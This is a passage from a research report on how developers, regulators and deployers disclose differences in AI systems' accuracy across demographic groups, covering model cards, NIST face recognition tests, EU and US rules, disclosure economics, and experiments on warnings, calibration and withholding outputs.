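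Participants wanted the information inside the software they use with patients, with a short summary first and more detail on request. Many of the clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model. The study probably understates this problem, because clinicians who agreed to spend up to an hour discussing model documentation are likely to be more interested in it than most doctors. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and eight of the 18 who did not take part said they had no time. The ranking of the three formats is less certain, because the researchers always showed them in the same order and varied the layout.

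### How often the fields are empty

A clinician who opens a model card may find the important part missing. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started from the 1,000 most popular models, kept only original models with English cards of at least 1,000 words, and took one per organisation, which left 48. They used an AI model to sort the text of each card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, then corrected the result by hand.

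| Field | Cards with nothing in it (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0 |
| Results for each factor | 14 |
| Unsuitable uses | 19 |
| Factors tested | 27 |
| Uncertainty of the results | 34 |
| Results for combinations of factors | 44 |
| Thresholds | 45 |

So at most 34 of the cards contained results for single subgroups. The true number may be much lower, because a "factor" can also be a type of camera or the lighting. Some of the blanks are reasonable, since several of the models generate text, speech or images and have no threshold for a positive result. But these were popular models with unusually long cards, so the average card on the site probably has more blanks. The count covers models that anyone can download, so it is weak evidence of how often makers of licensed medical devices publish subgroup results.

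Toma and colleagues also had an AI model write new cards from each model's files and research papers, without seeing the old card. The field for combinations was still empty in 41 of the 48. Most developers probably never ran these tests or never published the results, since the new cards should have recovered more results if developers had merely forgotten to copy them onto the card.

Automatically written text can make an empty model card look complete. When the first AI model sorted the existing cards, it gave 15 of the 48 an ethics section containing text that the developers had not written. In ten of those, it had copied the template's instructions.

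The documents that accompany chatbots have similar gaps. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public documents for three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed the languages it was "trained to work on", but not whether anyone had tested it in them. An audio test in 21 languages came with a single score of 39.2, which could hide large differences between languages. The release announcement for Qwen3-4B mentioned training in 119 languages, but the tests covered 63, which Dhar and colleagues had to establish by looking up the individual tests. The makers of OLMo 2 published one average safety score for six datasets. None of the three models came with the kind of breakdown a user would need, though three are too few to estimate how common such omissions are.

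### Newer formats

Mitchell and colleagues designed their model card for models with one task, such as detecting smiles. A general-purpose model has many abilities, and its score on a test can change considerably with the wording of the prompt. Dhar and colleagues argue that model cards do not require developers to link each claimed ability to a particular test, scoring method and prompt.

Their *EvalCard* does this in a short summary. It also lists the languages tested, the safety tests and any risk assessments by outsiders. Developers should publish it alongside the model, with a procedure for disputing the results. The format has space for evidence that laws such as the EU's AI Act may require.

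The EvalCard modestly improves the reporting of accuracy gaps. A Swahili speaker could learn from the card for Qwen3-4B that the tests included Swahili, but not how well the model scored in Swahili, unless the developer also published a table by language. The sample format has no field for results by sex, age or ethnicity.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that automatically gathers results scattered across company blogs, research papers and public rankings, so developers don't have to fill in another form. The site breaks each score down by family of tests, particular test, part of that test and scoring method, so a reader can trace a general claim about mathematics, for instance, to a score on one set of algebra problems.

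The website also shows whether someone else could repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result can be compared with others. It lists the missing settings by name for researchers and gives other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. That makes it unsafe to treat the difference between a model's scores for two languages as an accuracy gap when the scores come from different sources.

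The study found that outsiders document their tests slightly better than developers do. For 180 pairings that both had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers supplied none. The study did not count how many developers publish results by subgroup.

### Independent tests of face recognition

NIST publishes the best-known independent figures on accuracy gaps. Companies submit face recognition software, and NIST runs it on photographs it holds. In a *one-to-one* test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It makes a *false match* when it links photographs of two different people, and a *miss* when it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

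On its page *FRTE Demographics*, NIST describes how it tests for gaps in false matches. It sets each product's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then calculates the false match rate for groups that differ by region of birth, age and sex. It compares people only with others from the same group, because false matches mostly happen between similar faces.

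NIST summarises the results in several ways, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose that software produces 1, 10 and 100 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in three groups. The worst rate is 100 times the best. It is only 2.7 times the ordinary average of the three, which is 37. NIST also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean:

geometric mean = (1 × 10 × 100)^(1/3) = 10

By that measure the ratio is 10. A company could quote 2.7 and a critic 100, and both would be right. NIST publishes all three ratios.

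False matches vary between groups far more than misses do. According to *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a 2022 trade news report in Biometric Update, the worst group's miss rate was almost always between one and two times the geometric mean. For false matches, the ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, depending on the product. The company Corsight announced that its false match rates were equal for men and women across Black and white test groups. In NIST's results for the same period, Corsight's worst group had a false match rate more than 20 times the geometric mean.

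Misses and false matches also call for different remedies. NIST explains that misses depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. A deployer can correct both problems without changing the model. Better cameras won't remove the gap between groups in false matches, which appears even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups.

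Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the ranking of products had changed in more recent tests but the differences between groups persisted. Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph has improved more. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest products companies had submitted to NIST.

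### When the figures describe other conditions

Police often search for a face in a large database, which multiplies the opportunities for a false match. If the software treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

If the false match rate is three in 100,000 and the database holds 10,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match among them is 26%. For a group of the same size with ten times that rate, it is 95%. NIST warns that some search software works differently, so one-to-one results are not enough and the searches must also be tested.

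The photographs also differ. NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits taken from the front, which a shop's security camera seldom provides, so a buyer can't predict false positive rates in shops from portraits alone. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how federal regulators then banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. The regulators noted higher false positive rates in shops that mainly served Black and Asian communities.

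The groups in a public test may not match those a deployer cares about. In its tests of database searches, NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which is a poor guide for a Black woman born in London, for example. Other groups are left out entirely. In a test of iris recognition with more than 311,000 searches, NIST showed no results for races other than Black and white, or for people recorded as neither male nor female, because the samples were too small. NIST stated the omission and the reason for it, which many model cards do not do.

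A buyer also has to find the results for the right version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes an explanation that the latest version Cognitec had submitted to NIST fell between two of its other versions in accuracy and bias. NIST keeps results for older submissions online, so a buyer can look for the closest version, but may still have to ask the supplier how it relates to the product in use.

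Even accurate and relevant figures may not reach the person who acts on a match. NIST wrote its 2019 report on demographic effects for policymakers, developers, companies that assemble systems and the managers who run those systems. A police officer or shop guard depends on one of these readers to turn a table of false match rates into instructions.

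## Legal duties and commercial reasons to disclose

Few laws require a company to report how accurate its system is for different groups of people. The EU has adopted such a requirement but postponed it, and the US is about to abolish one for hospital software. The table shows the main rules as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Who must inform whom | What they must disclose | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
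| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer informs deployer | Accuracy, limits and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups | No, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs an affected person who asks | The system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Probably of no use before December 2027 |
| US health software rule HTI-1 | Software developer informs hospital | 31 facts about each predictive tool, including test results | Yes, until December 28, 2026 |
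| FDA guidance on AI devices | Manufacturer informs the FDA and users | Performance, including for subgroups, and known limits | Not binding |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer informs applicants and the public | Selection rates by sex and ethnicity | Yes, since July 2023 |

Britain has a broader duty, under which public bodies such as the police have to consider equality in their work.

### The EU's AI Act

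Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and police identification, and many medical devices. Article 13 requires the developer to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. The instructions must also cover performance for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used, but only "when appropriate".

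The Act doesn't specify when reporting is appropriate, which groups to report or which measure to use. A developer could argue that it had too few test cases from a group to publish a figure. That argument would be harder to make to the authorities. The developer must keep a technical file for them, and the requirement to include accuracy for specific groups in that file isn't qualified by "when appropriate". A regulator may therefore see a gap in accuracy that the hospital using the system doesn't.

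A warning in the instructions would have legal weight, because deployers have to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the instructions ruled out use on patients over 80, a hospital that used the system on them anyway would probably break the law. The Act also requires developers of many high-risk systems to put their instructions in a public database, but exempts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control.

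None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

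Even then, the Act will mostly not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A fixed model may therefore never come under Article 13, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A company that knows its model has an accuracy gap has some reason to leave the model alone, since a major redesign would bring it under the new duties.

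If a deployer uses a high-risk system in deciding to refuse someone a job or a loan, Article 86 lets that person ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendment also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a person refused a loan today probably can't rely on this right.

EU data protection law already gives people a narrower right, covering decisions made entirely by software. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit company had to explain which personal data it had used and how, and that providing a formula was not enough. US lenders likewise have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal. But a person can receive an accurate list of reasons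 without learning that the system is wrong three times as often for people like them. It is doubtful whether explanations of individual outputs can reveal such a gap.

### Hospital software in the US

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software, according to a briefing by the law firm Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

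A rule called HTI-1 has required developers of this software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The duty began in January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal. The attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its training data, its known risks and its performance. They include measures of "fairness", but developers can choose which measure to report. This is a serious weakness because a tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

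Hospitals also decide which staff can see the attributes (ONC, 2024), so a doctor might have to ask for them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to tell their managers and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

On October 26, 2026, ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage those tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from GAO, the government's auditor. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final version removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC therefore dropped many of its planned removals but kept this one. Pennic (2026), in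 *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the removal of the model card requirements as complete.

ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, adds that lighter certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the rule as a whole, so the figure doesn't show what the source attributes cost.

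A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. The interviews by Mingels and colleagues suggest that ONC is probably right about clinicians, but this is a weak reason to withhold the figures from the people who choose the software and have to check it for bias.

From December 28, a hospital that wants the figures will have to require them in its contract. A large hospital group may be able to insist, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. The anti-discrimination rule will still require hospitals that take federal money to look for decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. That search could miss an X-ray model that isn't given the patient's race but can detect it from the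 image.

Public records laws sometimes reveal figures that no disclosure rule covers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a pilot in which Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are not broken down by group, and a private hospital or software company would seldom have to release such records.

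### Labels on medical devices

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the patients they tested the device on, its performance (including for relevant subgroups), and its known limits. The guidance includes an example model card.

The FDA presents these as recommendations, and its guidance does not bind manufacturers even in final form. The underlying statute is binding and prohibits false or misleading labelling, and leaving out an important fact can make a label misleading. A manufacturer that hid a dangerous known gap might therefore break the law, but the statute does not require a table of results by subgroup. The FDA can still press for one when it reviews a device, because a manufacturer that ignores its advice risks a delay or a refusal. It has no such influence over the many decision tools in patient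 record software that it doesn't review as devices.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers to publish figures for each group, but the figures are not about accuracy. An employer that uses software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it. For software that selects applicants, the auditor calculates:

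impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. When the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

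An impact ratio of 1 means *demographic parity*: the groups receive favourable outcomes at the same rate, whether or not those outcomes are correct. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 of each are qualified. The software selects 300 men, of whom 270 are qualified, and 300 women, of whom 150 are qualified. The ratio is 1, but the software is wrong about 60 men and 300 women, so its accuracy is 94% for men and 70% for women.

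Software that makes no mistakes can also have a low impact ratio. If 300 men and 200 women were qualified, its ratio for women would be 0.67. A low ratio is still a good reason to investigate, since the definition of "qualified" may be flawed. But an applicant can't tell from the ratio how often the software is wrong about people like them, and an auditor can't calculate that without knowing who would have done the job well, which employers rarely learn about people they reject.

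Many employers seem not to publish even the ratios. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search 391 employers' websites, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

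### Why a company might disclose a gap voluntarily

Economists have a classic argument, called *unravelling*, that good companies will disclose their quality even if no law requires it, and that this will force most of the others to follow.

Suppose five companies sell similar software, and its accuracy for group B is 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. Buyers know these figures but not which product each belongs to. If all five are silent, buyers can only assume the average, 85%. The companies at 95% and 90% gain by publishing their figures. Buyers then know that a silent company must be at 85%, 80% or 75%, so they lower their assumption to 80%. The company at 85% now gains by publishing too. Buyers then assume 77.5% for the remaining two, so the company at 80% also publishes. Only one company is still silent, and buyers can infer that its accuracy is 75%.

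The argument holds only if companies know their own figures, can publish them cheaply and cannot fake them, and if buyers notice when a figure is missing and care about it. With accuracy gaps, often none of these conditions is met.

Many companies have never tested their product on group B. Suppose each of the five had a 50% chance of having done so, and buyers can't tell which ones did. A silent company may then simply not know its accuracy, so unravelling stops early. Companies that know their accuracy is 80% or 75% stay silent, because buyers assume that a silent company's accuracy is about 83%. A company that suspects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

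Companies can also choose which true figure to publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make information needlessly complicated. A software company can do all of this without lying, for example by publishing a high overall accuracy or whichever ratio between groups looks best. Buyers who see a page full of figures may not notice that the important one is missing.

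The people harmed by an accuracy gap are often not the buyers. An employer buys hiring software, for example, but rejected applicants never see the vendor's sales material. A hospital with few patients from group B may choose the product with the best overall accuracy and lose little if it is less accurate for that group. A company may also fear that someone will use its published gap as evidence in a discrimination case, which discourages disclosure even when customers would reward it.

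The blank fields that Toma and colleagues found in model cards are consistent with this theory. They are only a rough test of it, because many of those models are free to download and their makers may have no sales to lose.

In other markets, compulsory disclosure has often worked where voluntary disclosure did not. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food labels, where makers of healthier products volunteered nutritional information and makers of unhealthy ones often withheld it until the law required it. When hygiene grades were displayed prominently, restaurants improved their practices and customers moved to the better ones. But when US authorities published healthcare providers' results, some providers improved their figures by avoiding high-risk patients. A software company could similarly improve its figures by excluding group B from the product's intended use. That would protect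 patients in group B if the product was unsafe for them, but it would also leave them without a product.

### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

Disclosure can influence a market only if buyers respond sensibly to it. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people recruited online, who judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person made 30 decisions, either alone or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems, and earned a small bonus for every correct one. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

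The researchers varied the number of bad systems (three, six or nine out of ten) and what people knew about each system. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, either low or high. The label was true but incomplete, because a third of the bad systems had scored well in testing but failed in use. A final group also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which was enough to identify every bad system. The researchers tried this full disclosure only with nine bad systems.

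Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, but the set of systems changed each time, so they couldn't find a good one and stick with it. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of such decisions right without help. The table compares this with the accuracy they could expect from delegating, calculated from the design, and gives the measured benefit of the labels.

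| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy, choosing at random | Expected accuracy, avoiding low labels | Extra correct decisions in ten with accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

With six bad systems, people did worse delegating at random than deciding alone, but better delegating to a system with a high label. People who saw labels got better results because they chose better systems, not because they delegated more often.

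The labels helped less as bad systems became more common. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the task may have become mentally harder, or that the more capable participants stopped delegating. Part of the reason is that when nine systems were bad, so were three of the four with a high label. Even someone who used the labels perfectly would have picked a bad system 75% of the time.

People made about 30% more correct decisions with full disclosure than with no information. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was 90% accurate. As a result, they missed about five correct answers out of 30 on average. They may have overrated their own judgement, preferred to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

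People who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 decisions with immediate feedback. A doctor is much less likely to notice an accuracy gap unaided, because feedback may take months or never come, and only some patients belong to the affected group.

Like an overall accuracy figure, the labels hid some failures. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that an incomplete figure is better than none, as long as most products are decent. It is weaker evidence about accuracy gaps, because nobody saw results by subgroup and few real products are wrong 85% of the time. It also did not test the central step of the unravelling argument. The researchers made the same kind of disclosure for every system, so nobody had to judge a company that stayed silent while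 its rivals published their figures.

### What happened after an audit named companies

An outsider can publish the figures if the companies don't. *Gender Shades* did this for three companies. Buolamwini gave them their results before publication, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. To measure what happened next, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, using the same portraits and adding two companies.

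| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The first audit was public but did not name Amazon or Kairos, and in 2018 their error rates were in the range that the three named companies had started from. Publicity about an industry-wide problem may therefore do little to change an unnamed company's behavior, though this is uncertain without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos.

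The named companies may also have improved more on this test than in general, because they knew which portraits the auditors had used and could have focused on similar ones. IBM's product still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women after the update, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

The audit avoided several of the obstacles to unravelling. The auditors ran the test themselves, chose the measure, and listed the competing companies' results in the same table. They could also buy access to the products and test them with photographs they had collected. An outsider can rarely do the same with a hospital's sepsis model, because testing one requires both the software and the records of patients whose outcomes are known.

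## Warning the user at the moment of a decision

Published accuracy figures help only people who look them up, and doctors rarely do that between patients. A deployer that knows where its system is less accurate can change what the user sees with each output without changing the model. There are five main ways to do this.

| Device | What it needs | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
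| Describing weak spots | Test results by subgroup, and a way to recognise who belongs to each | The accuracy for cases like this one | The user doubts the output but has no better answer |
| Restating confidence by group | Enough past cases from each group | 75% instead of 90% | The user ignores the number, or the person's group is unknown |
| Withholding the output | A minimum level of confidence | A request to decide alone | The system is confidently wrong about the weaker group |
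| Listing possible answers | Past cases to set a cutoff | A longer list when the system is less certain | Long lists help less, and one group gets more of them |
| Describing instead of recommending | New wording | "Flagged for risk" instead of "call the police" | Users also give less weight to correct outputs |

### Describing where the system errs

The most direct warning is a sentence next to the output about how accurate the system is for that kind of case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third worked alone. Another third saw answers from an AI system that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest saw these answers too, with a warning on ten of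 their 30 items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items from one weak group, and 1 of 5 from another. In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

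In two of the tasks, people who had both the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. The 95% interval for the difference was 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. The AI and warnings made no difference for satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help and could spot the AI's mistakes themselves.

Cabrera and colleagues found that warnings affected people's decisions in two ways. First, warnings helped people correct the AI's mistakes. People who saw the AI's answers about woodpeckers did worse than people working alone, unless they also saw a warning. The second effect was more consistent: people relied more on the AI for items that had no warning. The researchers suggest that a system seems more dependable when its errors are confined to a few predictable groups. The extra reliance is useful if the AI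 is accurate enough on those items to justify it, but a doctor might also take the absence of a warning as reassurance about a group that nobody has tested.

The evidence for the warnings themselves is weaker than the headline result. People who saw the warnings had significantly higher overall accuracy only in comparison with people who had no AI. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with showing the AI's answers alone, though with about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

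The warnings also did not improve accuracy on the weak groups of reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who learns that the AI is right 20% of the time can reverse its answer. Reversing it in both weak groups and following it otherwise would have got 26 of 30 reviews right, compared with 22 for always following it. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. They had designed the warnings to be simple and to suggest an action, and had limited them to common or serious errors because people start to ignore constant alerts. A bare accuracy figure evidently did not suggest an action clearly enough.

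### Restating the confidence for each group

Many systems show a confidence level with each output. Suppose that outputs shown at 90% are right 90% of the time for group A but only 75% of the time for group B. The deployer can leave A's figure alone and show B's outputs at 75%. If it makes the same correction at every level of confidence, the system will have *calibration within groups*:

P(output is correct | stated confidence = c, group = g) = c

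A system is calibrated within groups when, for every group and every confidence level, the share of correct outputs equals the stated confidence. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), developers rarely check calibration across a whole population, let alone within groups.

To make the correction, the deployer takes past cases that the model was not trained on, sorts them by group and stated confidence, and counts how often the output was right. The deployer needs many cases to get a precise figure. If 40 outputs for group B had a stated confidence of 90%, and 30 of them were right, the 95% interval around the corrected figure of 75% would run from 60% to 86%.

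Restating the confidence does not correct any mistakes, and a calibrated figure can still be uninformative. If the system is right in 75% of group B cases, showing 75% on every one of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor tell the correct outputs from the incorrect ones.

The main objection is that the deployer has to know and use each person's group. Records are often incomplete, and using the group may be illegal. Under UK law, as Sargeant and colleagues explain, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and good motives are no defence. If a bank used an applicant's ethnicity to lower its confidence that she would repay, and then refused the loan, she could plausibly claim direct discrimination. The objection has less force in medicine, where lower confidence more often leads to another test than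 to a refusal.

Ignoring the group also has a drawback, because a single figure that is right on average can badly overstate the accuracy for group B. One compromise is to show the figures for both groups and let the doctor apply the one that fits the patient, so the software never needs to record the group. If something like poor image quality explains the gap, another compromise is to correct for that instead.

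### Helping people understand the number

People may not know how to interpret a percentage, so researchers have tried to make accuracy figures more intuitive. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment that used comparisons with familiar things. In it, 281 people decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's recommendation, which was correct for seven of the ten. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read both this figure and a statement that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

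Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. Their final decisions were right 54% of the time with the recommendation alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with an analogy. The drop with analogies was statistically significant. Everyone would have done better by always following the system. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw all three analogies. They knew much less about French trains than about weather forecasts, but relied on the system about as much whichever analogy they saw.

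He et al. suspect that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, people working without the system were right only 43% of the time. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they understand what 75% accuracy means. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, a doctor who learns that a system is 75% accurate for group B also needs to know how accurate doctors are for group B without it.

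Stating an AI system's confidence as a frequency may work better than stating it as a percentage. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) had 50 people without medical training judge whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer. Participants then saw the answers of an AI system that was right about 12 of the images. Some saw no confidence level, some saw the model's original percentage, some saw a calibrated percentage, and the rest saw the calibrated figure as a frequency: how many of 100 similar images the AI would call benign, and how many of those would really be benign.

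Only the people who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. Calibrating the percentage did not have this effect by itself. These results are a weak reason to write "about 75 of 100 outputs like this one are right" instead of "75% confidence", because only about a dozen people saw each format. None of the formats reduced over-reliance. When people started with the right answer and the AI gave the wrong one, they switched to the wrong answer 44% to 61% of the time, with no significant difference between the formats.

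### Withholding the output

If people follow doubtful outputs despite a warning, the deployer can hide those outputs. In *selective prediction*, the system shows an output only when its confidence is above a chosen level and refers the other cases to a human. The basic version does not use group membership, so it avoids the main objection to restating confidence, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

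*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. In one task, the model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the required confidence rose.

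This happens when the model makes a larger share of its mistakes with high confidence in one group than in another. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases from each group and withholds the 300 least confident outputs from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 outputs | 100 | 300 |
| Mistakes among the 300 withheld | 80 | 100 |
| Mistakes among the 700 shown | 20 | 200 |
| Accuracy before withholding | 90% | 70% |
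| Accuracy of the outputs shown | 97% | 71% |

Withholding removes most of the mistakes about A but leaves two-thirds of those about B, so the gap grows from 20 points to 26.

One task Jones and colleagues studied was detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors commonly drain this fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. Doctors may not have discovered these patients' illness yet. A minimum confidence level will not catch the error if the model predicts with high confidence that the patient is healthy. Jones and colleagues chose data in which models were already known to use such misleading shortcuts, so their results do not show how often withholding low-confidence predictions widens a gap in practice.

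The system may also withhold outputs more often for some groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that withholding outputs based on confidence affects small subgroups unevenly. The imbalance varies by trait. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts how school pupils will do on questions. The software withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender category, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. A deployer could even out these rates by setting a separate confidence threshold for each group, but it would then need to know which group each person belongs to.

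Sargeant and colleagues argue that an imbalance could amount to *indirect discrimination* in the UK, where the term means a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show every output and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They are less sure that a flag improves decisions, because a lender who sees one on a favourable output may reject the applicant out of caution. They also cite research in which most lenders' decisions to overrule a model were either no better than chance or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

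Withholding also rests on the assumption that people who see no output will decide as well as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They read real cases of patients who had suddenly become short of breath, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They handled the first three cases alone. For the next six, half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of an AI system's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

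The table covers only the decisions for which the software identified a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

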